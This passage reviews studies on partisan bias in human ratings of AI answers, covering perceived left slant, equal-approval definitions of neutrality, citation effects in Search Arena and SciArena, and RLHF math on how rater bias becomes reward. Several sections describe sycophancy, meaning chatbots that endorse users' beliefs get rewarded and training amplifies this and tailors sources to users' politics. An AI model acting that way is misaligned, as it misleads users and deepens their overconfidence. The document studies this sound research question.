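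The effect of a rater's ability may also depend on the subject. In *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026), people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the correct answer contradicted their position. But on some topics, higher ability went with more motivated judgments, and motivated reasoning was stronger on complex topics than on simple ones. *Bayesian or biased?*, an earlier experiment by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, compared people's political beliefs after new information with the beliefs implied by Bayes' rule. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to Bayes' rule, and there was little evidence that analytic thinking made political bias worse. Hiring more capable raters might therefore help with simple factual disputes but is less certain to help with complicated ones.

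Raters who compare AI answers are usually evaluating rather than arguing, so their situation is closer to Little and Nunnari's first experiment. That is a reason to expect less motivated reasoning from raters than from activists. But many of the questions that worry developers are about the subjects on which Thaler found motivated reasoning.

### Why the difference matters for ratings

If distrust is reasonable, evidence of a source's accuracy should reduce it. Suppose both readers in the tax example learn that someone checked the website's ten claims on unrelated subjects and found nine correct. A reliable site is 1.8 times as likely as an unreliable one to get a claim right (0.9 ÷ 0.5) and one-fifth as likely to get it wrong (0.1 ÷ 0.5), so it is about 40 times as likely to produce this record. The skeptic's trust should rise from 26% to 93% and the believer's from 62% to 98%, shrinking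 the gap from 36 points to 5.

A motivated skeptic might look for reasons to disregard the record. If they dismissed five of the nine correct claims as too easy, but still counted the mistake, their trust would rise to only 43%. So showing raters a publisher's record could help a lot if they distrust the publisher because of what they believe, but much less if they don't want the publisher to be right. Even a reasonable skeptic could object that accuracy about sports or weather is poor evidence of accuracy about taxes.

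Without such a record, a developer gets the same votes from both kinds of skeptic. Suppose 100 raters, all perfect Bayesians, compare two answers that differ only in the unfamiliar website they cite. One site says the tax would raise a lot of money, and the other says it wouldn't. Each rater chooses the answer whose site they find more reliable. If 60 raters give the first site's claim a 10% chance of being true and 40 give it a 90% chance, the second site will win by 60 votes to 40 whether or not it is right. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to prefer that site, although no rater reasoned badly.

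## How people on opposing sides rate AI answers

Suppose Democrats give an AI answer an average of 6 out of 7 and Republicans give it a 4. The answer may favor Democrats, and both groups may have judged it accurately. Or the answer may be even-handed, and Republicans may have marked it down because it didn't favor them. A developer should change the answer in the first case but not in the second. Two large American studies, with almost 390,000 ratings between them, help distinguish these possibilities.

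### A left slant that both parties see

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers. Harrison (2025) describes the results in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Participants compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants said whether one answer was more biased than the other, or whether both or neither were biased, and then which way the bias went. They made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each.

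On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. People thought OpenAI's o3 favored Democrats on 27 questions and neither party on the other three, but they thought one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro favored Democrats on six, Republicans on three and neither party on 21.

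Both parties saw a slant toward Democrats, and Republicans saw more of it, as in the relative version of the hostile media effect. Partisan bias could explain that difference, but it doesn't easily explain why Democrats saw any slant. If people noticed only slant against their own side, Democrats wouldn't have reported one in their favor.

*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) objects that some people answer such surveys insincerely, to send a partisan message. This could have inflated the Republicans' complaints, but Democrats would have no such reason to say that an answer favored them. A more serious possibility is that people in both parties had heard that AI systems lean left and therefore saw that lean in the answers. Hiding the models' names prevents reactions to a particular company, but not to AI in general.

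Westwood and colleagues also instructed models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex", and people found them less biased and better. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The instruction changed only the text, so people's judgments of slant must depend at least partly on what an answer says. But cautious wording may make an answer seem neutral even if the answer leaves out one side's best arguments.

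In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round of the research, covering models released by late summer 2025. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers that leaned toward their own party higher in quality than the other party's supporters did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. Hall concludes that Americans, on the whole, don't want AI models to echo their politics.

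That conclusion depends on which answers count as unslanted, and in this research the participants decided that. If people tend to call an answer unslanted when they agree with it, the answers they see as unslanted will get high ratings even from people who want to hear their own views. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to make the answers one-sided or balanced themselves.

### Ratings split by position on the issue

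In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. They also grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party. Party would have been a poor guide to those positions because most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

The study had four steps:

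1. For each issue, the researchers collected ten questions, almost all adapted from Reddit posts. Two were neutral, and the others favored one side more or less strongly.
2. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) each answered every question in about 150 words, with no instructions about politics. These were the default answers.
3. GPT-5.4 wrote three more answers to each question: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended with the tradeoffs. This brought the total to 1,600 answers.
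4. Each of 7,434 participants stated their position on four of the issues and read one answer about each. They didn't know which model had written it or how the researchers had prompted it. They then said how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response".

The researchers released the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. They converted each rating to a number, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with 0.5 for "neither". The table gives average approval across the 20 issues.

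| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People rated one-sided answers that agreed with them at about 0.75, equivalent to "agree". They rated one-sided answers that favored the other side at just under 0.5, so the typical reaction was closer to indifference than to anger.

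Balanced answers did well with both sides, scoring only 0.06 lower than answers that took the participant's side and about 0.2 higher than answers that took the other side. At these averages, a one-sided answer would outscore a balanced one only if more than about 78% of raters were on its side. The hostile media effect wasn't strong enough in this study to make participants rate balanced answers lowest.

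Balanced answers could do worse in pairwise comparisons, because even a slight preference for an answer that agrees with the rater can decide a vote. Participants in this study saw only one answer per issue, so their ratings don't show which of two answers they would have chosen.

The drop in approval for balanced answers also varied by issue. On abortion, the conservative side's approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued its own case. On moving money from the police to social services, the liberal side's approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to an answer including the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer about school vouchers that there were no other perspectives to consider. Such reactions were uncommon. Participants gave very low ratings across the seven statements to only 4% of the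 balanced answers they read, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones.

About 186 people rated each kind of answer on each issue, spread across ten questions and two sides, so a difference of a few points on one issue may be due to chance.

### Equal approval as a definition of neutrality

Stray and colleagues use these ratings to define political neutrality. An earlier statement of the idea, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, set two conditions, together called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

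The 2026 version is more precise. For a question x and a possible answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the approval score from one side and s₂(x, y) the score from the other. The definition then selects an answer in two stages:

1. Discard every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other answer scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x).
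2. From P(x), choose the answer with the smallest difference between the two scores, |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

The first stage is necessary because an answer can be equally unpopular with both sides. The two sides gave Grok's default answers almost the same average score, and they also nearly agreed on the balanced answers. But both sides rated the balanced answers 0.08 higher, so Grok's answers would fail the first stage if these averages came from a single question. When the researchers compared the eight kinds of answer issue by issue, Grok's defaults reached the frontier on 5% of issues and the balanced answers on 85%. The balanced answers were the final choice on 60% of issues, and no other kind was chosen on more than 15%.

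Grok's averages were equal, but its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation and taxes on the wealthy. A model can therefore look neutral overall because it leans left on some questions and right on others.

In the second stage, researchers could instead compare the ratio of the two scores or choose the answer whose lower score is highest. If researchers can adjust answers in small enough steps, and each side likes some answers more than the other side does, all three methods should pick the point where the scores are equal. With only eight kinds of answer, the methods could pick different ones, but they gave similar results in this study.

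Equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Stray and colleagues consider this a strength, because minorities often have less power. Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups the same can preserve existing injustices. Hall similarly thinks neutral AI models could reinforce the status quo. The definition also doesn't settle which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, but someone must still decide how many are enough.

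The definition shares its basic idea with bridging, which scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree. Both depend on the ratings measuring more than agreement.

### Fairness ratings that may still measure agreement

Developers who worry that raters approve of whatever they agree with might instead ask, for example, whether an answer is fair. Stray and colleagues asked participants not only whether they approved of an answer, but also how well it summarized the issue, whether it was fair, whether it included their view and whether it was biased against their view. Participants also rated whether they trusted the AI model and would use it again.

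Once Stray and colleagues reversed the bias scale, all seven ratings were positively correlated, and most of the correlations were strong. People who approved of an answer also tended to call it fair and to trust the model. Earlier research on newspapers also found that ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness all reflected one general impression. Stray and colleagues conclude that their questions measure a single thing, which they call ideologically motivated approval.

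If so, replacing "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer is fairer?" may still measure whether raters agree with the answer. The correlations alone don't prove this, because a clearly written answer could deserve high ratings on every question. Participants also answered the five questions about the response on one screen, which may have encouraged them to give similar ratings.

The one-sided answers provide better evidence that agreement affects fairness ratings. Average approval was up to 10% lower for balanced answers than for answers on people's own side, while fairness ratings were lower by 2% or less. If people had judged fairness separately from agreement, they should have rated the balanced answers as fairer, because the one-sided answers stated one side's arguments as facts and made no attempt to represent the other side.

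Questions about bias have a similar problem. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 3,285 people across three experiments talked about politics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged their views. Participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that challenged them as highly biased. Asking users to report bias could therefore reward chatbots for endorsing whatever the user believes, which is the kind of sycophancy a developer wants to prevent.

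A specific question can still be better than a general one. Westwood and colleagues pointed out to Fox Business that when a user clicks a "like" button, the developer doesn't learn whether the reaction was about slant. They instead asked people to judge slant itself, and many Democrats reported a slant in their own favor.

### Biased raters and slanted answers

The PARETO ratings suggest that raters are biased and that most default answers are slanted.

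The same model wrote the one-sided liberal and conservative answers, with the same instructions except for which side to argue. Raters who judged only how well an answer made its case would have given the two kinds similar scores on average. Instead, conservatives scored the conservative answers 0.27 higher than the liberal ones, and liberals scored the liberal ones 0.27 higher. This symmetry is consistent with the finding by Ditto and colleagues that liberals and conservatives are about equally biased.

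Conservatives rated GPT's default answers 0.12 lower than liberals did, but rated its balanced answers only 0.01 lower. If conservatives disliked AI or gave lower ratings in general, they should have marked down both kinds of answer. Nearly all of the 0.12 gap must therefore come from something in the default answers that appealed more to liberals.

An accurate answer that happens to support one side would produce the same gap, so the gap doesn't show that the default answers are wrong. Stray and colleagues limited this problem by choosing issues that depend more on values than on facts, such as whether people favor a carbon tax rather than whether the climate is changing. No study can establish the correct view of the death penalty, so it makes sense to ask whether an answer about it treats both sides equally.

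The results are less useful for factual disputes. Evidence can partly settle whether a higher tax would raise more money, and an answer that gave both predictions equal space could mislead people if the evidence strongly favored one. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Hall told Harrison that a factually correct answer may not always seem neutral, and that an AI model that says it is just giving the facts might seem biased.

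A slant can also come from the format of the answer. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* re-examines a Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words. It found that removing the limit reduced the share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments to 62%. Removing the test's other instructions as well, such as one to write at a ninth-grade level, reduced it to 34%. An answer with room for only one argument can present only one side. The default answers in PARETO had more room, at about 150 words, but longer answers might have shown a different slant.

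The wording of the user's question also affected ratings. Answers to politically charged questions got lower approval than answers to neutral questions about the same issues. Participants hadn't asked these questions themselves, and some may have disliked an answer for accepting the question's assumptions or for challenging them.

### Telling people that a chatbot is against them

Participants in both studies judged answers without knowing which model had written them. But ordinary users know which chatbot they are using, and they may have heard politicians call it biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such accusations on 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing.

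Everyone had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- One group saw no information about bias.
- Another read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced.
- A third read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward the other party's views.
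- The last group read the same warning along with facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the other party. Republicans saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats saw one of him with Donald Trump.

Participants rated their agreement with the misconception from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning, 0.93 among those who read about the training data, and 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also cut the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception from 34% to 22%. The general caution about bias had no detectable effect, so the reduction came from the claim that the chatbot favored the other party.

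The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans. It also didn't depend on whether the misconception suited the person's own party. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and the researchers found little evidence that they lost interest or dismissed what ChatGPT wrote.

The researchers assigned the warnings at random and gave ChatGPT the same instructions each time, so the difference must have started with what people believed about the chatbot. The conversations still differed, because ChatGPT was replying to people who argued with it more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the extra arguing fits motivated reasoning. But a reasonable person who is warned that a source may be skewed should also ask it more questions. The experiment didn't include a group that heard that ChatGPT favored their own party, which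 would have helped to distinguish partisan hostility from ordinary caution.

People who saw the strongest warning also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive. A well-publicized accusation could therefore lower one party's ratings of a model whose answers hadn't changed. A developer who compared ratings from before and after the accusation might wrongly conclude that the model had become more slanted.

A chatbot's politics sometimes have little effect on whether people accept its fact checks. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built one chatbot that took a left-leaning perspective and searched left-leaning outlets, and another that did the same on the right. In their first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, checked some with each chatbot, and rated them again. Trust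 in true headlines rose an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly called them true, and trust in false ones fell 0.78 when it correctly called them false. These changes were almost the same whether or not the chatbot shared the person's politics, except that people gained less trust in a true headline favoring the other side when they thought the chatbot was also far from their own views.

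The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast. DiGiuseppe and Robison challenged beliefs people already held and told them that the chatbot leaned toward the other party. He et al. asked about recent headlines, on which many people may have had no firm opinion, and only listed examples of the outlets each chatbot used. Both chatbots in the He et al. experiment also had to cite a fact-checking organization when possible, which may have reassured people who distrusted the other sources.

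In a second experiment, He and colleagues let 293 people choose a chatbot after seeing the lists of outlets. Most liberals (89%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, and most conservatives (64%) chose the right-leaning one. People can therefore prefer a chatbot on their own side even though they would accept corrections from either. A developer who recorded only their choices would overestimate how much the chatbot's politics affected their beliefs. People chose before reading any answers, so the results don't show how cited sources affect a choice between two answers.

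## What cited sources do to people's choices between AI answers

A large public record of people's choices between AI answers with citations comes from Search Arena, a website where visitors put their own questions to AI models that search the web. Two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or say both are bad. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks in the spring of 2025. The users came from 136 countries, about 19% of them in the United States.

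### More citations win votes

Miroyan and colleagues analyzed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which also links a reward model's scores to the odds of winning a comparison. They added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to see which were associated with winning. The table gives some of the coefficients. Its last column converts each one into the chance that an answer would win if it were one standard deviation ahead on that feature and otherwise equal. This conversion assumes that the researchers scaled the features in the usual way.

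| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Cites technology sites | 0.073 | 52% |
| Cites community sites and blogs | 0.061 | 52% |
| Cites social media | 0.057 | 51% |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

With this many votes, each coefficient's 95% confidence interval should extend roughly 0.04 on either side, so Wikipedia's would run from about −0.11 to −0.03.

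The number of citations mattered more than the type of source. The Wikipedia result may have little to do with trust. Miroyan and colleagues read losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question or too old for one about current events. One visitor who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited the sports section of a news outlet. King, Miroyan and Wu conclude in *Search Arena & What We’re Learning About Human Preference* that people trust answers from familiar sources such as YouTube and Reddit, but familiarity can't be the whole explanation because Wikipedia is at least as familiar.

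These categories are also too coarse to reveal political preferences. The American news category includes CNN and the New York Times as well as Fox News and Breitbart, so voters could care a great deal about which of these an answer cited without affecting the category's coefficient.

People favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Ding and colleagues similarly found that even random links raise trust. Participants in that experiment who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

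These results don't prove that citations themselves win votes, because a model that searches more widely will usually have both more pages to cite and more information to put in its answer. For example, one of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to retrieve a lot of web content and 57.6% at the medium setting. Visitors may have been responding partly to the extra information.

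### No detectable preference between news outlets

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied citations of news outlets in the same conversations. Of the 366,087 citations in the answers, 32,865 (9%) went to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet's politics from −1 (shared on Twitter mostly by registered Democrats) to 1 (shared mostly by registered Republicans), counting outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. Depending on which company made the model, left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of the news citations, and right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2%.

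Yang analyzed the 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the voter picked a winner, controlling for the answers' length, their number of citations and the share of those citations that went to news. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets was significantly related to which answer won, and all the 95% confidence intervals for their coefficients included zero. Longer answers still won more often. The number of citations was no longer significantly related to winning, although it had been in the full dataset.

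Yang suggests that people may not look closely at which sources an answer cites as long as it cites some. The data would also look much the same if people cared about publishers but disagreed about which ones were good.

### Why the null result doesn't settle the matter

Suppose 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans each choose between two equally good answers, one citing CNN and the other Fox News.

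| Voters | Choose the CNN answer | Choose the Fox News answer | Coefficient for citing CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Democrats | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.41 |
| 500 Republicans | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | −0.41 |
| All 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 0 |

Within each party, the publisher has about twice the effect that the number of citations had in Search Arena. But an analyst who didn't know the voters' parties would find no effect. Search Arena recorded voters' countries but not their politics, so nobody can split its votes by party.

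Yang's political categories may also have hidden some preferences. They are based on who shares an outlet's articles, so CNN and the New York Times count as centrist, although they are among the outlets that divide Democrats and Republicans most sharply in YouGov's survey. If a Republican rejected an answer for citing CNN, that choice would not count as a rejection of a left-leaning source. The left-leaning group also includes Le Monde, El País and the Chinese portal Sina, about which few American partisans have strong feelings.

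Yang had little chance to observe how users reacted to right-leaning outlets. The paper's percentages imply only about 300 citations to them in the whole dataset, and many of those would have been in conversations where the user didn't vote or where only one answer cited news.

Most of the questions weren't political. The largest groups of English-language questions that Miroyan and colleagues identified were about comparing technology (22%), markets (12%) and fictional or entertainment characters (11%). Somebody who wants to know which laptop to buy has little reason to care about a publisher's politics. Most of the people who voted on answers also lived outside the United States, where a preference between CNN and Fox News may be weak or absent. If the 19% of users who were American preferred the CNN answer by 60% to 40% and everyone else was indifferent, the CNN answer would win about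 52% of the votes, which corresponds to a coefficient of less than 0.08.

With 1,534 comparisons, each 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.10 on either side of the estimate, even under ideal conditions. If citing left-leaning news had as large an effect as citing Wikipedia, an analysis of this size would fail to detect it about seven times in ten.

Finally, voters may not have noticed the publishers. Search Arena showed citations as links in the text, with a list of references that visitors could expand. Someone who never opened the list or followed a link could vote without learning where the information came from. If so, the null result may depend on this layout, and a developer who told raters to check the sources might get a different result.

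Yang's result is still evidence that people in general don't strongly favor answers that cite left-leaning or high-quality news sources. It provides very little evidence about whether Democrats and Republicans differ in which sources they favor.

### Researchers who prefer fewer citations

People's preferences about citations look quite different on scientific questions. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 votes from 102 researchers on SciArena, a similar website for questions about research. SciArena retrieves up to 30 passages and abstracts from scientific papers and gives the same ones to two models, and each model writes an answer that cites them (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *SciArena*).

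Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and so does an answer that cites each of them twice. If seven of the second answer's eight citations went to one paper and the last to another, it would score 0.54.

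They also asked four AI models to judge the same pairs of answers, since developers often use AI judges in place of human raters. For each feature, the table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when it was one standard deviation ahead, with 95% confidence intervals. The estimates control for the answers' length, how much unique content each had and the age of the cited papers.

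| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) |
| Llama | 7.5 (5.6 to 9.4) | −2.1 (−3.3 to −0.9) |
| Gemma | 5.2 (3.1 to 7.2) | 1.4 (−0.3 to 3.1) |
| Qwen | 6.2 (4.7 to 7.7) | −0.4 (−1.7 to 0.9) |
| Skywork | 7.0 (4.6 to 9.5) | −12.8 (−15.8 to −9.8) |

The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of papers but had fewer citations overall. All four AI judges gave more weight to the range of papers than the researchers did, but they differed in how they weighed the number of citations. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge answers, penalized extra citations more than three times as heavily as the researchers did. A developer who replaced human raters with an AI judge would therefore get different preferences about citations, and the difference would depend on the judge.

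Hou and colleagues found the same pattern among human judges in a much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by people with doctoral-level expertise. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points (5.3 to 18.0), and more citations lowered it by 6.5 (0.1 to 12.9). The experts also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by 10.1 points (3.2 to 17.0), while none of the AI judges did so significantly. But all four AI judges were less likely to choose an answer when Hou and colleagues scrambled the words in the titles in its reference list or changed the publication years.

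### Why the two sets of results conflict

Search Arena's voters preferred answers with more citations and SciArena's voters didn't, but the two coefficients measure slightly different things. SciArena's coefficient holds the diversity of an answer's sources fixed, so adding citations mostly means citing the same papers again, which clutters the text without adding evidence. Miroyan and colleagues didn't measure diversity separately in Search Arena, so their coefficient for the number of citations includes any benefit from more varied sources.

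In Search Arena, an answer with more citations may have come from a model that found more information, but in SciArena both models worked from the same papers, so more citations did not indicate better research.

The voters also differed. A researcher can often recognize a paper and judge whether it belongs in the answer, while a member of the public may take the number of links as a sign of care. Zhao and colleagues also had both answers converted to plain text, which removed some of the formatting that can make an answer look thorough. Neither analysis is an experiment, so we can't tell how much each of these differences contributed.

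SciArena doesn't show how partisan publishers affect people's choices, because its answers cite only scientific papers. But it suggests that people's reactions to citations depend heavily on who they are and what they know, which is another reason not to generalize from Search Arena to a developer's own raters.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have swapped the publisher cited in an AI answer, asked people to choose between that answer and another, and recorded their politics. The closest is *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* (Zhu, Cheng and Chen, 2026), in which 682 Americans saw a piece of partisan misinformation, then an AI verdict citing a source on their own side, one on the other side or a third party. The source's politics mattered only in some combinations. Corrections worked better when a source on the participant's own side debunked a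 false story favoring that side. Participants judged one verdict at a time, though, so the experiment doesn't show which of two answers they would have picked.

He and colleagues made the sources' politics especially obvious, with a blue or red badge on each citation, and still found that a chatbot's politics had little effect on whether people accepted its fact checks. But their two chatbots also wrote from opposing political perspectives, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the sources from that of the writing.

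A direct test could borrow from the experiment by Zoizner and colleagues, which varied the outlet and other features of paired news posts at random. It would need the following:

1. **Two answers of similar quality to each question.** If the answers were identical apart from the publisher, participants would guess the purpose. The researchers should write two versions and randomly assign the publishers to them, so that each version appears equally often with each name.
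2. **Claims that both publishers really reported.** A news agency story that CNN and Fox News both carried would let the researchers change the name without inventing a citation.
3. **Some pairs with no publisher named.** These would show whether a name attracts one party, repels the other or does both.
4. **Assigned questions, with conclusions that favor each side.** Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to political questions more than others, possibly because they had asked questions that suited their own views. Varying the conclusion would also show whether a source is more persuasive when it goes against its usual politics.
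5. **Participants' party and their position on each issue.** Moderates need a group of their own, because they aren't necessarily neutral about outlets. When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot from a list of the outlets it used, 75% of moderates chose the left-leaning one.
6. **A record of who looked at the sources.** Otherwise, a null result could mean either that people ignored the publisher or that they never saw it.

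The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Suppose the publisher's name raised one answer's share of Democrats' choices from 50% to 53% and lowered its share of Republicans' choices from 50% to 47%. The researchers would need about 1,100 independent choices from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if each participant made several choices.

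## How biased ratings become a reward for congenial sources

Without a direct experiment, we don't know how much a publisher's name affects partisans' choices between AI answers. But if we assume a size for that effect, we can calculate how it would change a model trained on those choices.

### From votes to a reward gap

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores, or rewards, for the two answers:

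P(A beats B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If they are equal, each answer wins half the time, and if A is one point ahead, it wins 73% of the time. Training a reward model amounts to running the formula backward. The votes provide P, and the reward model looks for the gap that would produce it:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Suppose two equally good answers about a tax cite different outlets, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Of the raters, 65% lean left and the rest lean right, and each picks the answer citing the outlet that shares their leaning 70% of the time. The answer citing the left-leaning outlet then wins 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 56% of the votes, so the reward gap is ln(0.56 ÷ 0.44) = 0.24.

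Some votes may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often have no settled opinion on value-laden questions and form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Random votes would pull P toward 50% and shrink the gap, but the inconsistency Ghafouri and colleagues found was systematic, so more votes wouldn't necessarily average it out.

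### From a reward gap to the model's answers

Training then pursues these rewards, subject to the penalty for drifting from the original model. If it works perfectly, the result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

The number β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. A small penalty means a large β. For two answers, the formula becomes:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

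If the model originally cited each outlet half the time, its new odds of citing the left-leaning outlet are the odds from the vote raised to the power β. With β = 1, the model would cite that outlet 56% of the time, matching the votes. With β = 5, the odds would be (0.56 ÷ 0.44)⁵, or about 3.3 to 1, so the model would cite it 77% of the time. With β = 10, the share would be 92%. These values of β are illustrative, but they show how a narrow majority among raters can become a large one in the model's answers.

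The result also depends on how often the model cited each outlet to begin with. A model that already cited the left-leaning outlet 90% of the time would end at 97% with β = 5. A model that never cited the right-leaning outlet would not start to, whatever the reward, because its starting probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any number.

A tiny difference in score between outlets can have a large effect if a developer has the model write several answers and keeps the one that scores highest. If the answers differ only in the outlet they cite, the developer will keep one that cites the left-leaning outlet whenever there is one. When each of four answers has an even chance of citing that outlet, this happens 94% of the time. Real answers also differ in quality, so the outlet would decide only between answers with similar scores.

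### A fixed lean and sources tailored to the user

Now suppose that the prompt reveals the user's politics and that its raters share them. This could easily happen on a website where people vote on answers to their own questions. A left-leaning user's prompt then gets only left-leaning raters, who give 70% of their votes to the answer citing the left-leaning outlet. The reward gap is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85, and with β = 5 the share of outputs citing that outlet rises to about 99%. For a right-leaning user, the share citing the right-leaning outlet rises by the same amount.

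| Prompt and raters | Votes for the left-leaning outlet | Reward gap | Share of outputs citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of the user's politics; 65% of raters lean left | 56% | 0.24 | 77% |
| No sign of the user's politics; balanced pool | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Left-leaning user; raters share the user's politics | 70% | 0.85 | 99% |
| Right-leaning user; raters share the user's politics | 30% | −0.85 | 1% |

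A balanced pool, with equal numbers of raters from each side, removes the fixed lean but not the tailoring, because it changes how many prompts come from each side without changing who rates each prompt. An audit could easily miss the tailoring. If half of the users leaned each way, the tailored model would cite both outlets equally often overall, even though almost everyone saw only their own side's outlet.

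Assigning raters to prompts at random would help if raters favored their own side's sources. Each prompt would then get votes from both sides, and a balanced pool would produce no gap. But it wouldn't help if raters tried to pick the answer the user would like.

### When training amplifies a bias

Tailoring sources to a user's politics resembles sycophancy, for which there is a more general theory. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. They divide possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that don't, and work out when training makes agreement more common.

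Let p be the probability that the original model agrees. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among its agreeing answers and m₀ the average among the others. Then:

change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the original model nearly always agrees or nearly always disagrees, so training mostly affects answers to questions where the model sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed.

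The same formula works for citations if "cites the left-leaning outlet" replaces "agrees". In the tax example, p is 0.5 and the two rewards can be set at 0.12 and −0.12. With β = 5, m₁ is 1.83 and m₀ is 0.55, so the change is 0.27, and the share of outputs that cite the outlet rises from 50% to 77%.

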